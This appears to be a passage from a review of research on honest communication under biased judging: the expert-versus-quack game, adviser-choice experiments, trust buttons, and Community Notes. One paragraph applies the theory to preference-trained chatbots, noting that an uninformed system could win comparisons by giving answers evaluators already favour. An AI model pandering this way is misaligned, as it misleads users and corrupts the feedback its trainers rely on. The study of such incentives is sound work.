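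The result survives several changes to the model, although the quack doesn't always stop pandering. Suppose the judge initially thinks one speaker is twice as likely as the other to be the expert. If the favored speaker is the quack, she makes only moderate claims, between −0.5 and 0.5, because she wins many close cases on reputation anyway. The expert still tells the truth. The result also holds when both speakers have imperfect information, provided the quack knows only a blurred version of what the expert knows. If they have independent evidence, the proof no longer works. The game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge picks at random.

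Hörner and Onuchic apply their model mainly to chatbots that companies train by having people choose between two answers. In the model, a system with access to the relevant facts reports them truthfully, and only a system without access gives false answers. An evaluator who finds two answers equally credible should favour the less expected one, because tossing a coin would reward the uninformed system for telling people what they are inclined to accept.

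Hörner and Onuchic's judge is a Bayesian who doesn't care what the answer is, so their result doesn't cover motivated judges. The equilibrium looks especially vulnerable to wishful thinking because it depends on how the judge breaks ties. When two claims are equally credible, picking the more welcome one doesn't make him less accurate, so even a very small λ could determine which he picks. The quack would then do better by making welcome claims. Also, Thaler's competing senders both knew the right answer and differed only in honesty, whereas Hörner and Onuchic's speakers differ in what they know.

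### How people choose between two senders

In experiments, people tend to lean towards whoever agrees with them, which is the opposite of what the ideal judge does. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, asked 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions with two possible answers each. After answering each question, participants saw the answers of two computerized advisers, an expert and a populist. The expert always gave the correct answer, as judged by the consensus of academic economists. The populist gave whichever answer had been most popular in an earlier survey, and was right on only four questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked, but not which was which. They then chose one to answer all ten questions for them, earning £3.15 if they picked the expert and £1.05 if they picked the populist.

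Only 32.5 percent of participants picked the expert, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Among those who agreed with one adviser more than the other, 85 percent chose that adviser. Their choices could still be rational. Participants were often very confident in wrong answers, and Alysandratos and colleagues calculate that Bayesians with the same confidence would have picked the expert even less often, 28.5 percent of the time.

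In a second group, participants also learned how many questions they had got right, which was usually enough to identify the expert. For example, a participant who got four right must agree with the expert on exactly four answers. If she agrees with one adviser on four and the other on eight, the first adviser is the expert, however confident she was in her own answers. Yet only 42 percent of this group picked the expert. A third group saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, so their pride was not at stake. In that group, 34 percent picked the expert.

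The third group's result suggests that people choose badly mainly because they use agreement with their own views as a shortcut, not because they want to feel clever. People also have weaker wishes about the answers to economics questions than about the crime rate of immigrants. A populist sender would do well with judges like these even if λ were zero, so a rule that asks people to choose between senders could make pandering to priors worse. Hörner and Onuchic cite a survey by Angelucci and Prat (2024) that also suggests knowledge matters more than wishes. When people had to pick true political news stories from false ones, partisanship had an effect up to ten times smaller than differences in socioeconomic background did.

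Choosing well is also hard when both senders have a strong reason to lie. *What makes communication informative?*, by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, reports an experiment with 225 people in Istanbul, in groups of two senders and a receiver. Each sender had a quality between 0 and 50, and both senders knew both qualities. The receiver earned the quality of the sender he picked, while a sender earned 50 if he picked her and nothing otherwise. If everyone cares only about money, theory predicts that the messages will be useless to the receiver.

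When each sender could state only a number, receivers picked the better sender 49.6 percent of the time. The rate was the same when each sender could write a message of up to 500 characters, but it rose to 64 percent when the receiver could chat with each sender separately for three and a half minutes. Better senders mostly told the truth in all three versions, while worse ones tended to exaggerate their own quality and play down their rival's. Anbarci and colleagues find that receivers did well only when the senders made precise claims that agreed about who was better, which chatting made more common. In a chat, a receiver can ask for a number or confront one sender with what the other has said. Thaler's receivers saw a fixed sentence and couldn't ask questions, so his competition treatment lacked the feature that helped most here.

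Competition can also change what people say without changing what anyone believes. In *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, a sender promised the receiver a share of $10 but was free to give any amount once the receiver agreed to play. In the first round of the laboratory version, senders promised $4.80 on average when alone and $5.60 when two competed for the receiver. The amounts they planned to give hardly changed, and neither did the amounts receivers expected. A lone sender who promised $6 usually planned to give nothing, but with competition, a promise of $6 meant much the same as a promise of $5 from a lone sender.

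Receivers in this experiment understood the inflation and weren't misled by it on average. That may be easier with sums of money than with political facts. A receiver can deduct a dollar from every promise, but he can only believe more or less strongly that a crime rate is above 213. Thaler's receivers also didn't adjust their ratings to what senders stood to gain.

### Trust and distrust buttons

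The most encouraging evidence for rewarding trust comes from a simulated social media site. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread* that likes do little to encourage accuracy because people like false posts about as much as true ones. They added "trust" and "distrust" buttons and tested them in six experiments with a total of 951 participants.

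In the first experiment, 106 Democrats and Republicans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false. The share of true posts they marked "trust" was 9.9 percentage points higher than the share of false ones, compared with a gap of 6.0 points for "like". The share of false posts they marked "distrust" was 15.6 points higher than the share of true ones, compared with 3.4 points for "dislike". Both parties used "trust" and "distrust" more accurately than "like" and "dislike", with a wider margin among Democrats.

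The second experiment tested whether this feedback would change what people share. A new group of 288 people saw the same posts and chose whether to share or skip each one. Some then saw how many people trusted the post, and others saw how many distrusted, liked or disliked it. Another group saw no reactions. The participants thought other users were reacting in real time, but the numbers came from the first experiment.

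With trust or distrust feedback, participants shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. With likes or dislikes, or with no feedback, the gap was about 8.5 points. In the third experiment, which had 391 participants and showed trust and distrust counts together, the gap was 10.1 points with this feedback, 4.2 with likes and dislikes, and 0.8 with none. The buttons didn't make people share less, and both results held when Globig and colleagues repeated the experiments with new participants.

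A reward for being trusted made people more accurate in this study but less truthful in Thaler's. This may be because Thaler's senders knew the right answer, so the reward could only affect their willingness to give it, whereas Globig and colleagues' participants had to judge for themselves which posts were true. Without a reason to care, many may not have tried very hard. A statistical model of their choices and response times supports this explanation. With trust feedback, participants gave more weight to evidence that favoured the accurate choice, but they didn't demand more evidence before deciding. The same reward could therefore improve the behaviour of people who share carelessly and worsen that of people who know the facts.

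The audiences also differed. Thaler's senders often knew whether they were writing to a Republican or a Democrat, whereas the trust counts combined the reactions of both. If an evenly mixed crowd rated messages as Thaler's receivers did, a message that pleased Republicans and annoyed Democrats would average about 55 percent, and so would the opposite message, so a sender couldn't raise her score by taking sides. The third experiment used only 40 posts that Republicans and Democrats had trusted to a similar degree. This kept the comparison fair to both parties, but it also left out the posts on which a sender would gain most by pandering to one of them.

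Participants also saw the reactions after every post they shared, so they could learn that accurate posts got better reactions. Thaler's senders got no feedback. The crowd's reactions in Globig and colleagues' experiment were already fixed, so the crowd could not respond to the people sharing. On a real site, users choose whom to follow, and many would get their trust ratings from people who share their politics. The experiments are good evidence that trust buttons help when the audience is mixed and has some ability to tell true from false, but much weaker evidence about what would happen among like-minded followers.

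### Requiring both sides to agree

A platform can choose how to count ratings more easily than it can choose who follows whom. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts. Other users rate how helpful each note is, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other approve. The note's writer is the sender, and her reward is that readers see the note.

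A simple majority vote would let a large partisan group promote notes it liked and bury the rest, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains. The system therefore works out each rater's position on a hidden scale from the pattern of past ratings, without asking about politics. In simplified form, it treats a rating as

rating = h + s × x,

where x is the rater's position, −1 for one side and +1 for the other. The note's slant, s, is how much more one side likes it, and h is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for slant. X displays notes with a high enough h.

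Suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters are on the right and 20 are on the left. If 90 percent of the right and 30 percent of the left find it helpful, its overall approval is 78 percent. A second note that 65 percent of each side finds helpful would lose to it in a simple vote. But the first note has an s of 0.3 and an h of 0.6, while the second has an s of zero and an h of 0.65, so the second ranks higher.

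This rule is well suited to the bias in Thaler's model, which shifts the two parties' ratings of a message by λ/2 in opposite directions. If both sides have the same prior and the same λ, their biases cancel out, so h is what a Bayesian would have said and the bias ends up in s.

Honesty can be an equilibrium again if receivers from both sides rate the sender. Suppose she earns the average of one Republican's rating and one Democrat's, and both expect the truth. Whichever message she sends, the receiver who welcomes it rates it 1 and the other rates it 1 − λ/2. The average is 1 − λ/4 either way, so she gains nothing by lying and tells the truth however large γ is. If one receiver is more biased than the other, some of the temptation to lie returns. With a τ of 1 and λs of 0.6 and 0.2, she stays honest until γ reaches 10, compared with about 3.33 if only the more biased receiver rated her.

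The weakness of this rule is that a message must be good enough for both sides. With a λ of 0.6, the disappointed side rates even a message that is certainly true at only 0.7. If a platform required a rating of at least 0.75 from each side, senders would no longer gain by pandering on such a question, but they wouldn't gain by being honest either.

Where the two sides can agree, the system seems able to criticize one more than the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes to compare the parties, as described in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. The paper itself, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, reports 131 percent more flagged posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Raters evidently don't just trade approvals so that each side gets equal blame. But the figure doesn't measure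 how accurate the notes are, and the rule may miss misleading posts from one party more often than from the other.

People also seem to take a correction better when it comes from a group. *Individual Misinformation Tagging Reinforces Echo Chambers; Collective Tagging Does Not* compares two kinds of correction on the platform. People immediately engaged less with politically diverse content after another user replied to them with a link to a fact-checking site, while those who received a Community Note briefly engaged with slightly more varied content. A reward that depends on both sides may therefore avoid driving people towards the like-minded audiences that encourage pandering.

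The system does worst on the subjects that divide people most, as the model suggests. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes rated by March 2025, their 135 million ratings, and data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that the agreement rule itself leaves too much polarizing content without notes, which makes it risky to rely on during elections.

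In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, for example, a rumour spread that one candidate had received none of a batch of 24,000 votes, and one post about it got 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes pointing out that this was false. Many users rated the notes, but no note won approval from both sides. More raters would not have helped, because the notes needed approval from the people who wanted to believe the rumour.

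Agreement also takes time. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it, so someone who posts a popular falsehood is usually rewarded before the writer of a truthful note gets any reward.

None of these studies measures whether the agreement rule makes writers more honest. They cover which notes X displays and how readers respond, and researchers usually can't tell whether the writer of a rejected note was lying or mistaken. A direct test would repeat Thaler's experiment with senders who earn money only when a Republican and a Democrat both find the same message truthful.
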